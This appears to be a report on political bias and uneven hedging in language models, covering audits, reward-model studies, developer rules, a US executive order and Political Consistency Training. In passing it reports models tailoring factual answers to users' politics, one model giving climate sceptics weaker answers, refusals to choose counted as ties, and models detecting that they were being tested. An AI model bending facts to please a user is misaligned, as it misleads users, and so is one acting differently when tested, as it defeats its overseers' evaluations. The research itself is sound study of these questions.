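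The finding also seems to conflict with Timoneda's audit, in which four of six systems stated the climate consensus firmly even to declared sceptics. The studies covered different topics and ran their conversations differently, which may explain the conflict. Timoneda's users followed a fixed script, while Bisbee and colleagues had language models improvise the users' side, which gave users more chance to draw a chatbot towards their view.

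A user's background can affect an answer even if the user never discusses politics. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They placed each conversation before 132 yes-or-no questions on politically charged topics, then measured how probable "Yes" and "No" were in the next answer. The wording of the questions never changed, so any difference between groups of users came from the earlier conversation or from chance.

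Both models in the study, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, gave more liberal answers to women than to men and to Hispanic users than to white users. They gave more conservative answers to older users and to Black users. The result for Black users may not apply to Black Americans, because the vast majority of Black people in the conversation data were from Africa.

These shifts were probably small for any one answer. The researchers' chart of gender and ethnicity effects extends only to about 0.1 in log-odds, which would move a probability of 50 percent to about 52.5 percent. The models could also have responded to what people said, including their opinions, as well as to their style of speech. Some people may have mentioned their age or ethnicity, and many had been told to discuss their values or something controversial.

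The question "Do humans cause climate change?" has a settled answer, but the researchers also asked questions that don't, such as whether school vouchers improve student performance and whether bans on assault weapons significantly reduce mass shootings. This doesn't undermine their main finding, because they compared answers across users instead of marking them right or wrong, but it means the study can't show how often a user's background changes a model's answer about a well-supported claim.

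### Controlling for the user in a hedging test

A tester can separate accommodation from directional asymmetry by posing as different users and asking each time about the same claims. In the invented results below, each number is the hedge score for claims inconvenient to the left minus the score for claims inconvenient to the right.

| Model | Gap with a progressive user | Gap with no information | Gap with a conservative user |
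|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| Z | 14 | 12 | −10 |

Model X has a directional asymmetry because it hedges more on claims inconvenient to the left, whoever asks. Model Y hedges more on claims inconvenient to the user's side, so it has no fixed direction. Model Z treats an unknown user much like a progressive one, as Törnberg and Schimmel believe the models in their audit did. A tester who gave no information about the user would report gaps of 10 for X and 12 for Z, and wrongly conclude that the two models behave alike.

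The regression from the earlier section can include this with two more terms:

H = a + bU + cS + dD + e(S × D) + gP + f(D × P)

P is the user's politics, coded +1/2 for progressive and −1/2 for conservative. The coefficient g measures extra hedging with one kind of user on every claim. f is the gap for progressives minus the gap for conservatives, and d is now the average of those two gaps when salience is low. If the claims in the table all have low salience, d is 10 and f is 0 for X, d is 0 and f is 24 for Y, and d is 2 and f is 24 for Z.

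The tester should report separately the answers given to users whose politics are unknown. Many people never mention their politics to a chatbot, and Model Z's gap for them is 12, compared with an average of 2.

To isolate the effect of the user, the question has to stay the same for every user. OpenAI's slanted prompts can't do this because they changed the question's wording along with the user's apparent politics. A plain factual question is also safer than "I want your view", which invites an opinion. Open questions in everyday language should make a model less likely to infer that a researcher is testing it, since the multiple-choice format was the clue that models cited most.

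How the tester reveals the user's politics can also affect the results. A model may treat a label such as "conservative" as an instruction, while an argument for a policy gives it something to dispute. Testing other cues, such as the user's employer or a few earlier remarks, would show whether the result depends on the kind of cue. Some users should instead mention an identity with little political meaning, such as being retired, to show how much the answers change when a model learns anything at all about the user.

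Products such as ChatGPT can also carry information from one conversation to another. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) examined how custom instructions and memory alter ChatGPT's responses, taking political orientation into account. A tester should turn both features off and start a new conversation for each question. Otherwise, a progressive user's remarks about rent could affect the next answer about taxes. The judge should not see the user's description, because the judge might excuse a caveat for one kind of user and penalise it for another.

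## Where an asymmetry could come from and what training changes

A language model learns first from text and then from feedback on its answers. Either stage could teach it to hedge more on facts that are inconvenient to one political side, and the likely causes would produce different patterns of hedging.

| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts | Where the extra hedging would appear |
|---|---|---|
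| Training text with more caveats on one side's claims | Directional asymmetry | In the model even before post-training |
| Raters who scrutinize one side's claims more | Directional asymmetry | Only after post-training |
| Rewards for answers that every side approves | Salience-driven caution | On any claim that one side dislikes |
| Rules against demeaning groups | Directional asymmetry on some subjects | On claims about religion, race and similar traits |

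Most of the evidence on these causes concerns partisan lean, so it tests the predictions only indirectly.

### Training text and human raters

If writers usually add a caveat about tenants to the finding on rent control but seldom qualify the finding on tax cuts, a model that learns to predict their words will tend to do the same, even if nobody at the company that trained it intended this.

Human raters could have a similar effect during post-training. In a common method, people choose the better of two answers, and developers use these choices to train a reward model that predicts how much people will like an answer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose raters check an unqualified statement about rent control for missing context but accept an equally unqualified one about tax cuts. The reward model will then give higher scores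 to answers with caveats on rent control but not on tax cuts, and the language model will learn to hedge only on rent control. If raters instead checked only the statement about tax cuts, the model would learn to hedge on that topic.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested for political bias in three public reward models trained on people's preferences. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

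This suggests that human feedback can push a model left, but it doesn't show that raters scrutinized the right's claims more closely. Some of the lean may also predate the ratings, because a reward model starts from a model that has already learned from text. But Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which models leaned further right before post-training than after it. That suggests post-training caused the lean, though it may not have caused any gap in hedging.

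A tester could separate the two causes by comparing how much a model hedges before and after post-training, if the developer has published both versions. The earlier version tends to continue text instead of answering questions, so the tester would have to give it the start of an answer to complete.

### Rewarding answers that every side approves

Developers could also reward approval from all political sides at once. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a controversy and ask whether it fairly includes their view alongside others. The best answer has the same approval rate on every side, and that rate is as high as possible. Stray suggests training a model to predict these survey results. Developers could then use its predictions as a reward.

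Stray asked a small Llama model several times whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer concluded that it was not, another that it may be, and a third gave arguments for both positions without choosing one. Stray thinks the third is probably the right default, though only a survey could confirm that it would do best.

The same standard can reward evasion when a fact is settled. The approval rates below are invented, and the last column simplifies Stray's standard by scoring each answer by the lower of the two sides' approval rates.

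| Answer | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent limits, flat | 40% | 85% | 40 |
| Rent limits, hedged | 65% | 65% | 65 |
| Tax cuts, flat | 85% | 40% | 40 |
| Tax cuts, hedged | 65% | 65% | 65 |

The hedged answer scores higher on both subjects, so a model trained on these scores would show salience-driven caution. But that symmetry depends on both sides being equally willing to approve an unwelcome answer. If 70 percent of people on the left approved the flat answer about rent limits, that answer would score 70, more than the hedged one, and the model would hedge only on tax cuts. A reward that treats both sides alike can therefore produce a directional asymmetry that favours the less tolerant side.

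Stray argues that if people value accuracy, they will not approve an answer that leaves out important evidence. He also thinks it would be tiresome to keep hedging a fact such as the roundness of the Earth, but he would accommodate a user who believed in a flat Earth by including the best arguments for it. He might include them for everyone if an important policy debate depended on the question. Important policy debates do depend on how tax cuts affect revenue and how rent limits affect housing, so this exception could cover many of the facts in a hedging test. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 study by excluding factual questions.

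### Rules against demeaning groups

Developers also tell models not to demean people because of traits such as religion or race. OpenAI's published rules for its models include the heading "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the newsletter writer thezvi. Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 4.7 to be wary of humor based on stereotypes, "including stereotypes of majority groups", in instructions that Phan and colleagues reprint.

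Even a neutrally worded rule, such as one to hedge on claims that reflect badly on a protected group, can have uneven effects. Suppose a test has ten claims inconvenient to each side. Six of the left-inconvenient claims reflect badly on a protected group, but only two of the right-inconvenient ones do. If the rule adds 20 points of hedging to each of those claims, average hedging rises by 12 points on the left-inconvenient claims and 4 on the right-inconvenient ones. The model appears to favor the left by 8 points, although it has applied the rule identically to every group. If the six and two were swapped, it would appear to favor the right.

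A model could also apply the rule more strictly to statements about minorities than to statements about majorities, which may be why GPT-5.5 criticized Christianity more freely than Islam.

### Reward models trained on true and false statements

People may prefer an answer because it is true, helpful or harmless, so a political lean in a reward model trained on their preferences could come from any of these. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models solely to score true statements above false ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of small models with openly documented training data, on four datasets.

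- SciQ contains questions about science.
- FEVER contains facts about entities described on Wikipedia.
- TruthfulQA contains questions meant to draw false answers from language models.
- The fourth dataset contains 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote.

The researchers trained each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset five times, on different portions of the data. In 11 of the 12, the reward models gave the left-leaning political statements higher scores on average. The lean usually grew with the size of the model.

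The researchers checked whether political content in the training data could explain this. They found some in about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of each of the other datasets, and removed it before training the models. They also checked whether true statements and left-leaning statements shared a style. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word.

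To test whether style explained the reward models' lean, researchers trained a much simpler model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the dataset written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style probably explains the lean there. Its results on the other three datasets did not match the reward models' lean, which remained unexplained.

The lean also varied by topic. Each figure below is the overall lean in Fulay and colleagues' regression plus the adjustment for that topic. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different reward scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

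| Topic | Trained on people's preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | 0.02 |
| Taxation | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | 0.15 |

The models trained on preferences leaned left most strongly on climate change. The models trained on truth leaned less than a third as far left on that topic, and leaned left most strongly on labor unions. They also preferred right-leaning statements about the death penalty.

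These results are dated, since the study came out in 2024 and its largest Pythia model had 6.9 billion parameters. They also concern partisan statements, and a reward model that scores a union's argument above an employer's may still give a high score to an unhedged statement of the rent finding. A more direct test would have a reward model score an unhedged and a hedged answer for each matched claim. If the caveat raised the score for rent but not for taxes, training on that reward would teach the asymmetry.

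Phan and colleagues cite the study as a sign that developers need to correct political bias deliberately, while another paper that draws on it treats the lean as a natural result of honesty.

### Must an honest model lean left?

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Developers define harmlessness through values such as fairness and inclusion, which Hagendorff associates with the left. Their guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to many conservatives. An honest model also has to contradict people who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, and he says such denial is more common on the far right. He concludes that researchers who call the lean a problem are arguing against efforts to make models safe and truthful.

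Part of his evidence comes from studies in which liberals scored higher on openness and reflective thinking, and others in which left-led governments spent less on the military and reduced inequality. Averages like these cannot show how an honest model would answer a particular question. Whether lower military spending reduces harm is also politically disputed, because supporters of higher spending believe it deters war.

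The argument about harm has a similar weakness. Opponents of abortion see it as a grave harm to the unborn, while supporters of abortion rights see bans as a grave harm to women. An instruction to avoid harm supports neither side until someone decides whose harm counts. Developers may well decide in ways that favor the left, as Hagendorff says, but they could decide differently, so the lean is not inevitable.

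Current models differ in how far they lean. Phan and colleagues had models choose between pairs of policy proposals and placed the results on a scale where a simulated Joe Biden scored −9.4 and a simulated Donald Trump scored 9.7. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0, and Grok 4.3 scored 3.0. Claude's score may be too close to the middle because it sometimes refused to choose, and the researchers counted those refusals as ties.

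Hagendorff could answer that Grok moved right by becoming less honest. Timoneda's audit gives this some support, because Grok 4.3 gave climate sceptics weaker answers than it gave other users. But one model's answers on one subject can't show that every honest model must lean left.

He bases his argument about honesty partly on Fulay and colleagues' study. He suggests that training for truth increased the left lean because scientific consensus on subjects like climate and public health agrees with liberal positions. The results by topic don't fit that explanation well. The truth-trained models leaned furthest left on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and hardly leaned at all on healthcare. The researchers had also removed the climate examples they found in the training data.

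Hagendorff's examples of facts that an honest model must defend are inconvenient to the right. Such a model must also defend equally settled facts that are inconvenient to the left, such as the rent finding.

So even if Hagendorff is right about values, his argument doesn't justify unequal hedging on equally supported facts. A model could rank fairness above tradition and still report what rent limits do. He objects that giving fringe claims equal weight would sacrifice honesty to make a model look neutral. The same objection applies to a model that calls the rent finding "a debated topic" to protect a progressive policy.

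### What developers and governments ask for

Anthropic has published examples of the traits it rewards in Claude's training. One is that Claude avoids strong partisan stances on issues it believes are complex and on which reasonable people can disagree, which leaves it free to state a settled finding. The trait of answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal isn't limited to such issues. Some readers would see the tax finding as a liberal's answer and the rent finding as a conservative's, so a judge that applied this trait strictly would reward hedging on both.

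Under another trait, Claude should present objective data, but it is not Claude's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". A user who believes that tax cuts pay for themselves should therefore still get the evidence, though perhaps in gentler words. Anthropic also lists factual accuracy on any topic among its goals for Claude. It calls this training experimental and regularly revises the traits, so the examples it published in November 2025 do not fully describe how it trains Claude now.

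OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, include a section on seeking the truth together with the user. It says models should avoid steering users to serve an agenda and should be objective by default. OpenAI's own bias test allows models to state settled facts without hedging.

Users and developers can override much of the Model Spec. A product built on an OpenAI model could therefore hedge differently from ChatGPT, so a tester should record the instructions that each product uses. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company would be "adjudicating morality" if its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. That is a much stronger reason for restraint on values than for hedging on facts.

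The US government has its own rules for the models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July, calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI outputs. The federal budget director, Vought (2025), explains the order's two principles to agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

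- Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
- Ideological neutrality means being nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The truth-seeking principle nearly defines calibrated hedging. A model that called both the tax and rent findings debatable would violate this principle, even though it treated both sides alike. It is less clear whether an accidental gap in hedging between the two sides would violate the neutrality principle, because the rule for developers covers only judgments they build in intentionally.

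In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* said it was unclear how companies could comply with the order. Vought's memo partly clarified this in December. New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The requirements do not cover national security systems, though the memo encourages agencies to apply them there.

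The memo requires agencies to request basic documents, such as a model's system card, and lets them ask for more. Some of the optional material would help in testing for hedging: the system prompt's guidance for cases where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, the results of tests with paired political prompts, and scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. A model that hedged equally on both kinds of question would be poorly calibrated. But the memo sets no passing score, and it doesn't require vendors to compare hedging on facts inconvenient to each side.

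The Department of Energy (2026) was applying the memo to its own purchases in May 2026. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The order could also create an asymmetry. It singles out an ideology associated with the left, so vendors may search harder for bias that favors the left than for bias toward the right. A vendor that feared losing contracts might train its model to soften facts that are inconvenient to the right. This is only a prediction, but agencies could check for it by requiring tests with matched claims from both sides.

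### What a system prompt changes

Instructions alone can make a model more symmetrical, but they have a drawback. Phan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on their mirrored prompts with and without the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website.

| Measure | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 64.3% | 52.4% |
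| Average | 51.8% | 51.6% |

Claude's instructions require it to end persuasive content with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, even when it agrees with the position. The helpfulness judge penalizes long caveats, so part of the drop in helpfulness scores follows directly from the instructions. Claude treated the two sides more alike, but gave fewer users the full argument they had requested.

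This is reasonable on a contested question, but the instruction also covers requests to argue for empirical positions. If a user asked for the case that tax cuts don't pay for themselves, or that rent limits haven't helped affordable housing, Claude would close with a section on the other side. That would add unnecessary doubt to either fact, which is salience-driven caution. The instruction wouldn't apply if the user only asked whether tax cuts pay for themselves.

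### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues developed Political Consistency Training to improve both scores at once. They used it on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, judges score them, and the training makes the model more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring ones.

The topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model picked about 500 with a clear divide between left and right. The researchers used these to create 500 prompts that ask how good or bad a particular position, policy or person is, and 500 that say "Tell me about" the topic.

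For the first kind, a helpfulness judge scores each answer from 0 to 5. An answer that refuses the request, or presents both sides without substance, scores 1 and gets a reward of −2. A direct answer with specific evidence scores 4 and gets a reward of 1. If it also deals with strong opposing views in a measured tone, it scores 5 and gets a reward of 2.

For the second kind, a sentiment judge compares the answer with two anchors. These are accounts of the same topic that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote with a hidden slant, one to the left and one to the right. The judge places the answer between them and also rates its substance. The reward multiplies the two results:

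reward = balance × substance

Balance is worth 4 at the midpoint between the anchors, 2 for a moderate slant either way, and 1 for a slant as strong as an anchor's. Substance is worth 0, 1 or 3.

| Substance of the answer | Slant as strong as an anchor's | Moderate slant | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken, or facts without any evaluation (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some detail but an empty conclusion (1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
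| Evidence and a real conclusion (3) | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The researchers multiply the scores for balance and informativeness because a model can easily look balanced by saying nothing of substance. If they added the scores, an empty answer at the midpoint would get 4 + 0 = 4, the same as a substantive answer with a strong slant (1 + 3 = 4). With multiplication, the empty answer gets 0, so the model is rewarded for balance only if its answer is also informative.

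After training, Qwen3-14B's Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent, beating every commercial model in the comparison on both measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training and GPT-5.5 was the judge for these results, so the model had not just learned to score well with the judge used to test it. The size of the improvement still depends on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, Sentiment Consistency rose only from 20.6 to 45.2 percent.

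The training prompts and the test share the wording "Tell me how good X is", and the judges for both use the same list of biased techniques, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar material. On Anthropic's mirrored prompts, which are a more independent check, the model's even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 percent and its refusals fell from 4 percent to zero.

The share of responses with opposing perspectives rose only slightly, from 39 to 43 percent. So the model did not become more helpful by dropping its caveats, at least on Anthropic's prompts. This share doesn't separate facts from opinions, so it can't show whether hedging on settled facts changed.

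### Could the midpoint teach hedging on facts?

Rewarding the midpoint between two partisan accounts makes sense when the evidence is also in the middle, but on a settled question the evidence may support one of the accounts. Suppose the right-wing anchor on rent control states plainly that rent limits haven't improved affordable housing, while the left-wing anchor puts the finding in a late sentence full of caveats. The judge may then rate an answer that states the finding without caveats as moderately right-wing and give it a 6. An answer that softens the finding but still reaches a conclusion could get a 12.

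The reward discourages complete evasion, because an answer at the midpoint with an empty conclusion earns only 4. But if the judge thought the flat answer was as slanted as the right-wing anchor, the flat answer would earn 3, less than the one with the empty conclusion.

The same thing could happen in reverse with tax cuts, where the left-wing anchor would state the finding plainly. If the anchors were equally slanted, training would encourage the model to soften findings on both subjects, producing salience-driven caution. If one side's anchors were more extreme, the midpoint would move towards that side and the model could learn a directional asymmetry. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that any imbalance in the anchors would carry over to the trained model.

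In the check of the anchors, Gemini almost never refused to write one side's account, and its two accounts differed strongly on 94.4 percent of topics. This makes an obvious imbalance less likely. But the check compares the accounts only with each other, so it doesn't measure how far either is from the evidence.

Phan and colleagues answer the wider concern by saying that their training targets only the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing framings and maintains consensus positions. Several parts of the design support this claim. The instructions for writing the anchors forbid incorrect claims, and the judge's list of biased techniques includes false balance. If both anchors state a fact plainly, an answer that repeats it should not look slanted.

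The reply is weaker when one anchor softens a fact without denying it. Both accounts can then be accurate but differ in how firmly they state the finding. Phan and colleagues concede that the midpoint on an issue "is not necessarily the consensus position", though they were discussing policy preferences.

Their results don't show whether training changes hedging on settled facts. A tester could measure this by giving Qwen3-14B, before and after training, matched pairs of claims from the two sides and settled claims on topics that aren't politically heated. If hedging increased equally on both sides' claims but not on the unheated ones, that would suggest that the midpoint teaches the model to be cautious about politically salient topics. A larger increase on one side's claims would suggest that the anchors were uneven.
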